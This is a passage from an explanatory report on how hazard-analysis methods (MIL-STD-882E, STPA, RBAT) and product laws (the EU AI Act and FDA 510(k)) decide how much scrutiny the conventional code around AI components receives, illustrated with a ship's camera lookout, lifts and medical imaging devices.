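MIL-STD-882E ranks software by its control over a hazard rather than by its technology. Analysts first place each function in one of five software control categories. They then combine the category with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index, where 1 demands the most work. For a catastrophic hazard, the results are:

| Control category | Role of the software | Criticality index |
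|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for an independent intervention | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete the action, or has independent backups | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
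| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

In the radar version of the lookout, the alarm rule would probably belong in category 3, because an officer also watched the sea and decided whether to turn. In the camera version, the alarm leads to a turn with no officer involved, so the same code moves to category 1 or 2. For a catastrophic collision, its index changes from 2 to the stricter 1. At index 1, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) adds analysis of the code itself to the tasks for index 2. A screening rule based on familiarity would have omitted this analysis.

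Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on weapon safety for the US Navy, see a gap in how the standard handles AI, because an AI function with an index of 1 would need code-level analysis that probably can't be done on a learned model. Until better methods exist, they advise giving AI functions less autonomy, aiming for category 3 when the hazard is catastrophic. On a ship, a developer might do this by adding an independent guard, which would itself need thorough analysis.

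The categories are less helpful for code that affects the rudder only indirectly. For example, a mistake in the lookout's image resizing can pass through the detector, the tracker and the alarm rule and lead to a collision. Analysts have to trace that path before they can choose a category.

### One alarm, four steps

Khlaaf also considers System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) necessary, because it examines how parts of a system interact. STPA, Leveson and Thomas's method, has four steps, which *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises and applies to AI. The lookout's alarm illustrates the steps.

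**Step 1: define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, here deaths and damage to ships. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as coming too close to another vessel. They also draw a boundary around what the developer can influence, which includes the lookout, the navigation system and the steering, but not the other vessel.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. Each controller has a process model, its representation of the situation. On this ship, the alarm works as a command. While it sounds, the navigation system turns the ship away from danger, and when the alarm stops, the system returns the ship to its planned heading. The camera sends feedback about other vessels. Because it is fixed to the ship, every turn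 changes what it can see.

**Step 3: find unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask how it could cause a hazard in four ways.

| How the command could be unsafe | The alarm |
|---|---|
| Missing | It does not sound when another ship is on a collision course |
| Given when it should not be | It sounds for a false detection, and the ship turns towards a third vessel |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sounds when the other ship is too close to avoid |
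| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops before the other ship has passed |

In step 4, analysts look for reasons why each unsafe action might occur, including missing feedback, a wrong process model and a faulty rule. They turn the resulting scenarios into safety requirements.

The last row of the table leads to a hazard that a component-by-component screening could easily miss. Suppose the camera covers 25 degrees on either side of the bow, and another ship approaches from dead ahead. The alarm sounds and the ship turns 30 degrees to starboard. The alarm then stops, both because the predicted passing distance is now above the half-mile limit and because the other ship is now 30 degrees to port, outside the camera's view, so the tracker deletes it after five seconds. The navigation system returns the ship to its planned heading, the camera finds the other ship again, the alarm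 sounds, and the ship turns again.

If both ships travel at 10 knots and start three nautical miles apart, holding the first turn would make them pass each other at about 0.78 nautical miles. If the ship spends half its time on each heading, that distance will be less than 0.4 nautical miles, which is inside the limit. The other crew would also see the ship swinging back and forth and not know what it would do next.

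Nothing has failed in this scenario. The detector recognises the other ship in every image that contains it. The tracker and the alarm rule work as specified, and both use code that has been in service for years in the radar version. In that version, the antenna covered every direction, and an officer would have known to hold the turn until the other ship had passed.

Tests with recorded voyages would probably not expose the hazard either, because recorded images don't change when the software orders a turn. A simulation would expose it if it included the steering and the camera's limited view. The developer could fix the hazard fairly simply in the conventional code, by keeping the alarm on until the other ship has passed and stopping the tracker from deleting objects that are merely out of view.

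A good analyst who checks the components one by one might also find this problem, for example by asking what happens if the camera loses sight of a ship. STPA makes analysts more likely to find it because it requires them to ask what happens if the alarm stops too soon.

### STPA for systems that learn

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin injector, and an image generator for film storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps worked but needed some changes, and they published those changes as a guideline called PHASE.

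Leveson and Thomas define losses broadly, but most STPA guidance deals with machinery that can injure people. One change in PHASE is that analysts also look for harms such as loss of privacy or creative diversity.

Another change lets a component's role depend on how people use it. Like the lookout's alarm, the sepsis system can change roles this way. It is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its warnings, it effectively controls what they do, even though its code is the same.

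PHASE also adds scenarios in which a system's abilities change after the first analysis, and retraining, updates or wider use may outpace the safeguards. Rismani and colleagues regard such scenarios as specific to AI, although the abilities of conventional software can also grow after its first analysis, as those of MCAS did.

The study's sepsis case supports the argument for analysing interactions. An audit could find that the warning model is accurate enough, but a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood a warning or trusted it too much. An audit of only the model or its training data would not reveal that hazard. This is a reasoned example, since the study did not count how many hazards other methods would have missed.

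### Who performs each action, and who supervises it?

The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. Like the Japanese procedure for MEGURI2040, RBAT uses conventional shipping as its baseline. But its analysis starts from the ship's functions, so it does not exclude equipment merely because it is familiar.

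*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 steps. Analysts first divide the ship's mission into functions, and the functions into control actions, until a single person or computer system performs each action. They also list the other systems and people that each action depends on. Next, they ask how each action could go wrong, using eight guidewords similar to the questions in STPA. Finally, they identify who or what supervises the action and could prevent an accident.

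The supervisor must be independent of whatever performs the action. Kvinnesland and colleagues explain why with the example of a thruster control system that receives commands from a navigation system. The thruster control system can detect commands that are late, corrupted or out of range. But a command can still be wrong when it arrives on time, intact and within range. Detecting that may require an independent view of what the ship is doing.

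RBAT rates protection on six levels: low, moderate, medium, high, very high and extremely high. A system's own fault detection can be rated "moderate" at most, because one software mistake might both cause a fault and disable the code that should detect it. Each independent protective measure normally raises the rating by one level, provided it works regardless of what caused the problem.

The lookout's limiter misses turns that are readable but wrong, so it would not raise the rating for collisions. A guard with its own radar might raise that rating from moderate to medium. A person on shore watching the ship's camera could be another measure, but not if the camera itself is faulty.

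A function can still get extra credit for a good record. If the ship often uses a protective function in normal operation, such as holding its position, analysts may estimate how many hours a year the function is likely to be out of order and how often the ship will need it during those hours. They have to justify and document the estimate. Analysts using RBAT thus treat operating experience as evidence about one function and still do the analysis.

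Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker (2024), in *RBAT Part 3 Final Report*, count it as a strength that RBAT doesn't need estimates of how often failures occur. For each scenario, analysts instead combine the severity of the worst outcome, the strength of the protection, and how often the ship meets the conditions in which an accident could happen.

This can produce a different ranking from severity alone. In one example from the method description, a harbour speed limit of five knots makes a collision between ships unlikely to kill anyone. A collision with a kayak could still be fatal at that speed, and radar may not detect a kayak, so fewer protective measures work. Kayaks may therefore pose the greater remaining risk, even though the ship meets fewer of them than other ships. For the lookout, a radar guard could be credited with reducing the risk of hitting ships but not kayaks.

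### Do these methods find more hazards?

The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is mixed. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner reported an experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and collision avoidance for aircraft. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements, but took beginners longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The sample was too small to be conclusive, and experienced analysts might get different results.

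A few years later, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues published a case study that applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. They found less difference than the earlier study had, with the two methods giving similar results. This evidence is also limited, because one research group analysed one system. Neither study followed a product into service, so neither shows which method prevents more accidents.

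STPA and RBAT also take a lot of work. For the insulin injector, Rismani met with two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generator, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She and her colleagues drew nine control diagrams for the three systems. Part of this effort went into developing the PHASE guideline, but they acknowledge that using it takes expertise and time.

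An RBAT analysis can quickly become large. The method has eight guidewords and six categories of cause, such as random hardware failures, operator failures and sabotage, so each control function has 48 possible combinations. If each of the lookout's six conventional parts performed one function, there would be 288 combinations. Kvinnesland and colleagues advise analysts to merge equivalent scenarios and, for those that can't cause harm, to note briefly why.

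That advice keeps the work manageable, but it requires care. According to RBAT, an action that stops too soon is often equivalent to one that never happened, but this is not true of the lookout's alarm. An alarm that never sounds leaves the ship on its old heading, while one that stops too soon makes the ship swing back and forth. Under RBAT's test for equivalence, analysts should keep these scenarios separate because different protective measures apply, but a hurried team might combine them.

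The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts choose the boundary, the losses and the simplifications, and that careless ones can leave out whatever is inconvenient. They suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. If one analyst finds the swinging ship and another doesn't, that is evidence that the second list is incomplete. Analysts using RBAT also judge for themselves whether a protective measure qualifies, but they have to record their assumptions.

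The analysis also has no obvious stopping point. A list of components eventually ends, but analysts can always add another cause to a scenario or widen the boundary to include another organisation. A project can set a practical rule, such as stopping once the team has reviewed every command and the last round has produced no new requirements, though this would not prove that the analysis is complete. A developer can limit the work by using STPA for the few commands that could directly cause serious harm, such as the lookout's alarm, and ordinary reviews for the internal details of each part.

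### Adapting what engineers already know

DNV is more optimistic than Khlaaf about using established methods. In announcing a position paper on AI, DNV (2026) argues that engineers can adapt the risk management of safety-critical industries instead of starting from zero. The company sells risk management services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the paper offers principles rather than test results.

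Khlaaf and DNV disagree less than they seem to. Khlaaf objects to transferring safety levels and hardware methods to learned models without regard for their limits, but she also wants to adapt an established system-level standard. DNV wants to model the whole system, including people, equipment and surroundings, because some risks cannot be seen by examining the AI component alone. Both would probably agree that the lookout needs an analysis of the whole ship. They differ more in emphasis, since Khlaaf stresses how much is still missing for the learned core.

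DNV intends its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 for systems that contain AI, and DNV-RP-A203, its practice on technology qualification, for technology in general. The DNV slides *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) explain how companies can share assurance work. Each company produces an assurance module containing its claims and the evidence for them, and contracts keep the modules consistent. For example, the maker of the lookout's detector could supply one module and the shipbuilder another.

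This arrangement divides the system, as EASA and ISO do, but keeps a shared model of the whole. It may be the most practical compromise, because a shipbuilder often can't inspect a supplier's detector. It could still fail, as in the example of the swinging ship, if each supplier has good evidence for its own module but nobody has made a claim about when a turn is finished. One company therefore has to be responsible for the hazards of the complete ship.

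### Better questions for screening

Analysts can use these methods to screen components without doing a full STPA on each one. They can ask four questions about a component rather than only whether it is familiar.

To determine whether an error in a component can lead to harm, analysts trace the component's output through other software and people until it reaches a hazard or clearly can't. They consider outputs that are on time and within range but wrong, as well as cases in which every part works as specified. The control categories of MIL-STD-882E help them judge how much could still stop an error from causing harm. The path matters more than the component's size, so a few lines of image-resizing code may need more attention than a large program that draws the ship's on-screen menus.

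Analysts list and test the component's assumptions about the model, such as the tracker's need for steady labels, and plan for what happens if one is false. They also look for assumptions about the rest of the loop. For example, the tracker treats an object without new detections as gone, but this can be wrong when the ship turns, even if the model is perfect.

Kvinnesland and colleagues offer four ways to check whether protections are independent. Two systems may share a physical or software part, such as a processor. The same event, such as a fire in the room that houses them, may damage both. They may rely on the same service, such as the power supply. They may also have the same requirements or design, and so the same mistakes, as the two inertial reference units on Ariane 5 did. This last problem is the easiest to miss with two conventional programs, because they may run on separate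 computers and look independent on a diagram.

A new version of the component, a retrained model, a new area of operation or a new connection to the output would each be a reason to reopen the decision. A change in staffing can also make an old decision wrong. In one of RBAT's examples, an operator on shore has to watch a ship continuously during certain parts of a voyage. If the same operator later supervises two ships that enter port at the same time, this supervision may no longer count as protection. Kvinnesland and colleagues advise treating the assumptions behind an analysis as safety requirements, so that someone has to check them.

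For a component that analysts decide to treat lightly, the answers might fill half a page. They are useful because another engineer can disagree with them. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that "the tracker is safe if labels change at most once in 1,000 images" but has little to check in "the tracker is established technology".

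## How do product laws decide which software gets lighter review?

Product laws also screen software, but the results create legal duties. The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for AI systems classed as high-risk. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through a comparison with an earlier device. Neither the Act nor US medical device law has a separate category for the conventional code around a learned model, so the scrutiny that code gets depends mainly on what the whole product does and what its failure could cause.

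### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that this leaves some software outside the Act, including some systems that make decisions automatically.

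This border differs from the one between learned and conventional software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess products. The list includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation, which can consist entirely of explicit instructions. A program that finds a ship's route by searching through possible paths might therefore be an AI system, but the lookout's limiter, which makes a few comparisons, almost certainly is not.

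The definition also covers a system, not just a model. A neural network that detects obstacles in a lift doorway needs code to read the camera, resize the images and apply a threshold. If the lift's AI system is high-risk and includes that code, the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness apply to the whole system. A fault in the resizing code could make the system breach them even if the network works well.

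### When AI in a product is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the law. The listed laws cover products including lifts, toys, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

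A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as when a vision system stops a robot because someone has come too close. It is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although its purpose is not safety, the AI is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. AI that only plans heating times to save energy is not a safety component if its mistakes could cause only a cold room, a higher bill or similarly minor harm.

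This test depends only on what the system is for and what happens if it fails, so a familiar method gets no credit for its record, even if it has controlled lift doors successfully for 20 years. The Commission's idea of failure is broad enough to include many faults in a wrapper. It covers late outputs, missed detections and gradual drift, and the possible causes include programming errors and input in an unexpected format.

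A conventional safeguard might take an AI system out of the high-risk class. Suppose the maker of the gas appliance adds a simple cut-off, with its own sensor, that stops the gas when it detects carbon monoxide or loss of flame. The maker could argue that an AI failure no longer endangers anyone. A regulator might reject this argument, especially if the AI and the cut-off share a processor. If the regulator accepts it, the high-risk requirements will not apply to the AI, and they never applied to the cut-off on its own because it is not an AI system. The law on gas appliances still covers both, but the AI's classification now depends on a conventional part that the AI Act does not cover.

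The third-party assessment condition applies to the product rather than the component, so AI whose failure is dangerous can still fall outside the high-risk class. For example, a smart thermostat's failure might leave a frail person in a dangerously cold house, which would make its AI a safety component. But under the 2026 amendments, the thermostat does not meet the condition if it needs third-party assessment only because of risks such as radio interference.

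Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The Commission's draft still treats the AI in those products as high-risk, so manufacturers can't avoid the high-risk class by choosing self-assessment.

### What this means for the wrapper

If the AI in a lift is high-risk, its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks across the whole AI system. Conventional code outside that system, such as the code that controls the lift's motor, is still covered by the law on lifts. If the AI is not high-risk, the lift law is the main source of safety requirements for the wrapper too. The high-risk label therefore adds to the existing requirements without replacing them. According to the European Parliament and Council, the added requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable model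 behaviour.

As with other divided analyses, someone still has to examine the connection between the door detector and the motor code. The doors could close on a passenger if the detector misses an obstacle in one image and the motor code acts on that image alone.

The Act requires suppliers of components or tools for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This rule covers conventional software as well as learned components, but it exempts suppliers who publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If the lift maker buys its tracking code, the seller has to help explain it, but the lift maker has to do that work itself if it downloads the same code under an open-source licence.

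The lookout would probably be regulated differently. For several kinds of transport, the AI Act defines which AI is high-risk but leaves the detailed requirements to the laws on those products, which are due to add equivalent requirements over time. The same arrangement covers marine equipment and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery. The lookout's detector is partly meant to prevent collisions, so it could be high-risk, but most of its developer's resulting duties would come from the rules for marine equipment.

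### Exceptions for minor tasks

The Act also lists uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, that are high-risk whether or not the AI is part of a product. These uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. For these uses only, Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that performs one of four kinds of minor task. The examples below are based on the European Commission's.

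| Exception | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as useful or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing the decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for new cases |
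| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

These exceptions depend on how a task affects a decision, although they resemble an engineer's reasons for treating simple code lightly. If software converts a scanned form into text and another model uses that text to rank applicants, a conversion error can keep someone from getting a job. The Commission therefore assesses a system split into modules as a whole. A module loses its exemption if the combined system materially influences individual decisions in a high-risk use. To stay exempt, the module must be genuinely separable and must not contribute to outputs that have such an influence.

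Providers also can't get the AI Act's exemption just by adding a human reviewer, because a person's involvement matters only as evidence that the AI's own task is minor. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, the lookout's alarm rule fell into a less demanding category because an officer was on the bridge. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work, can never use the AI Act's exemption.

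The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exceptions narrowly, but it does not add a separate test of remaining risk. A provider may therefore treat a system as not high-risk if it meets one of the four conditions and does no profiling, even if some risk remains. The exceptions are quicker to apply than a hazard analysis, but a provider that describes the system's task as more limited than it is could miss a serious hazard.

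The exceptions do not apply to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), so they would not help the makers of the lift or the lookout.

### The guidelines and the new dates

The European Commission published the official draft of the guidelines in three parts on 19 May 2026 and invited comments. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

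The draft also predates the July amendments and quotes the previous definition of a safety component. Much of its explanation still holds, because the new definition describes a safety function in almost the same words as the draft. The amendments also state that AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. They keep the failure test, so the AI in the gas appliance would still be a safety component if its failure could cause a fire.

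The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The new dates apply whether or not the technical standards are ready.

Systems already on the market by then are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

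This is the closest the AI Act comes to an exemption for established technology. It is weaker than the engineering versions because it requires no record of safe use, so a system could qualify even if the company sold its first unit the day before the deadline. The exemption's scope will also depend heavily on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

The European Parliament and Council give several reasons for narrowing and delaying the rules. Standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The old definition of a safety component risked covering AI that posed little danger. Most EU companies are small, and a product maker that already has a risk management system should not have to build a second one for AI. These reasons are sensible, particularly the last, because a single system makes it easier to analyse the model and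 the conventional code together. However, until the delayed rules apply, products with the same hazards can reach the market without meeting the new requirements.

### Medical devices: comparison with an earlier product

US law relies much more on similarity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices of moderate risk under section 510(k) of the federal law on food, drugs and cosmetics. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. This is a legal version of the similarity arguments that engineers use. The FDA's 2014 guidance on the process has five main steps:

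1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, and the FDA checks that it is legally on the market.
2. The FDA decides whether the two devices have the same intended use. If they do not, they are not equivalent.
3. It compares their technological characteristics, which include materials, design and source of energy. If these are the same, the new device can be equivalent.
4. If they differ, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If so, the devices are not equivalent.
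5. If the questions are the same, the FDA decides whether the manufacturer's test methods are acceptable and whether the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device that fails the comparison usually goes through a procedure called De Novo classification if it is a new type with low or moderate risk. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must prove that the device itself is safe and effective.

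The fourth step is the hardest to apply to AI. Suppose a doctor outlines a lump in a lung scan, and existing software calculates the lump's volume with a formula. A new product has the same intended use, but a neural network draws the outline. The question "How accurate is the measurement?" applies equally to both products, and the manufacturer can answer it with test data. But the question "Does accuracy fall for patients unlike those in the training data?" hardly arises for the formula. The result therefore depends on how broadly the FDA frames the question, just as the tracker's function seemed unchanged or new depending on the description.

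The conventional code is not compared separately. The volume formula may be identical in both products, but it now receives its outlines from a network, and the manufacturer has to show that the complete measurement is accurate. This requirement is useful because testing the complete measurement can expose a mismatch between the network and the formula.

The FDA also decides how much software documentation it wants by the harm a fault could cause, regardless of whether the technology is familiar. Under its 2023 guidance, a manufacturer has to supply the fuller set if a fault in any of the device's software functions could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer must judge this risk before accounting for protective measures. A conventional function that controls a radiation dose would therefore need the fuller documentation even if it had a safeguard.

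### Products with several functions

Many products combine medical functions with others that the FDA does not review. In its 2020 policy on products with multiple functions, the FDA treats each distinct purpose as a function. Software that stores, transfers and analyses patient data has three functions, and the FDA might review only the analysis.

If the lung software also booked appointments, the FDA would not review the booking function itself, but the manufacturer would have to consider whether it could affect the measurements. The booking function might, for example, use up the computer's memory or attach a scan to the wrong patient. If it could increase the risk or make the measurements worse, the manufacturer would have to assess that effect, reduce it where necessary and include it in the application. The policy encourages manufacturers to keep functions separate in the design, which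 makes such effects less likely and easier to assess.

This is one of the better legal models for screening conventional software because it allows lighter treatment for a function with no medical purpose but still requires a check of its connections. It would not exempt most of a wrapper, though. Code that resizes a scan for the neural network has no separate purpose for the user, so the FDA reviews it as part of the measuring function.

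### What studies of AI devices have found

An AI device's predicate does not have to contain AI. In a 2023 study, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through their predicates. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed along the chain. These figures are out of date, because a manufacturer today can choose from hundreds of AI devices as predicates. But some of those devices were cleared by comparison with conventional software, so the older decisions still matter.

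A chain of comparisons can also hide a large change. One product might measure a lump that a doctor has found, the next might outline it automatically, and a third might suggest where to look. Each could resemble the one before it, but a doctor might use the third quite differently from the first. European railway rules address this by making companies count recent small changes together. Under 510(k), the manufacturer compares its device only with the predicate it has chosen.

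How much this matters depends on the tests at the fifth step. In a 2025 study, Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for another 218. Only 41 of the 505 studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomised trials.

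A device without a clinical study may still have been tested. Manufacturers often test software on stored scans or artificial objects of known size, which may be enough for a simple measurement, and the public summaries leave out much of what the FDA sees. But tests on stored data do not show how doctors respond to the output. The FDA asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of all 510(k) applications, according to its 2014 guidance.

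### What recalls can show

Two other studies from 2025 looked at recalls. Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, in 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. John Lin and colleagues studied 691 devices cleared by 2023 and found that 40 had been recalled a total of 113 times, mainly because of software problems. The two samples overlap, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

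These recalls show that faults reached the market and that users or manufacturers often found them quickly. They do not show how many faults were in the learned core, because "software problems" covers a wrong measurement whether it comes from a neural network, from code that confuses millimetres with centimetres, or from a mismatch between the two.

Recall counts also depend on how much people use a device. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which affects one scan in 100,000. Hospitals use one device for two million scans and the other for 2,000. The first will produce about 20 wrong results, and someone will probably notice. The second has a 98% chance of producing none, so a lack of recalls is very weak evidence that it has no fault.

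Lee and colleagues found that recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. They also found that publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. Those companies may have made worse devices, but they may also have sold more of them or monitored them more closely. Devices with and without clinical validation also differ in age, purpose and number of users, which could explain the difference in their recalls.

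Recalls can't show whether 510(k) is worse than another route, because nearly all AI devices came through it and there is no good comparison group. The few that went through premarket approval were mostly more dangerous devices, which might have more recalls even after a stricter review. A fairer study would compare similar devices with similar use and count the serious faults in each part of the software, but public recall data rarely contain enough detail.

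### The case for the faster route

Regulators and manufacturers defend 510(k) partly because it is quick and cheap. The FDA aims to decide on an application within 90 days of review time, and the law sets the standard fee at 4.5% of the fee for premarket approval. Avoiding clinical trials can save much more. If every improvement to a scanner needed a new trial, manufacturers might take longer to fix known faults, and patients would wait longer for better devices.

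When a device's technology differs from that of the device it is compared with under 510(k), the manufacturer has to supply performance data, and the FDA can ask for a clinical study. In this respect, 510(k) is stricter than an engineering exemption that accepts a component because its technology is familiar.

Critics reply that the comparison is only as good as the predicate. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not reliably establish safety and effectiveness, because many predicates had never been evaluated for either. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA disagreed and kept it. For AI devices, good data on the complete device can make up for a weak predicate. If the data are limited, the FDA has to rely on a similarity to the predicate that may not extend to the learned core.

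The FDA has since added a way to handle retraining. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test each one and what effects the change could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the lung software, such a plan could require the company to retest the volume formula with outlines from each retrained network, even if nobody has edited the formula.
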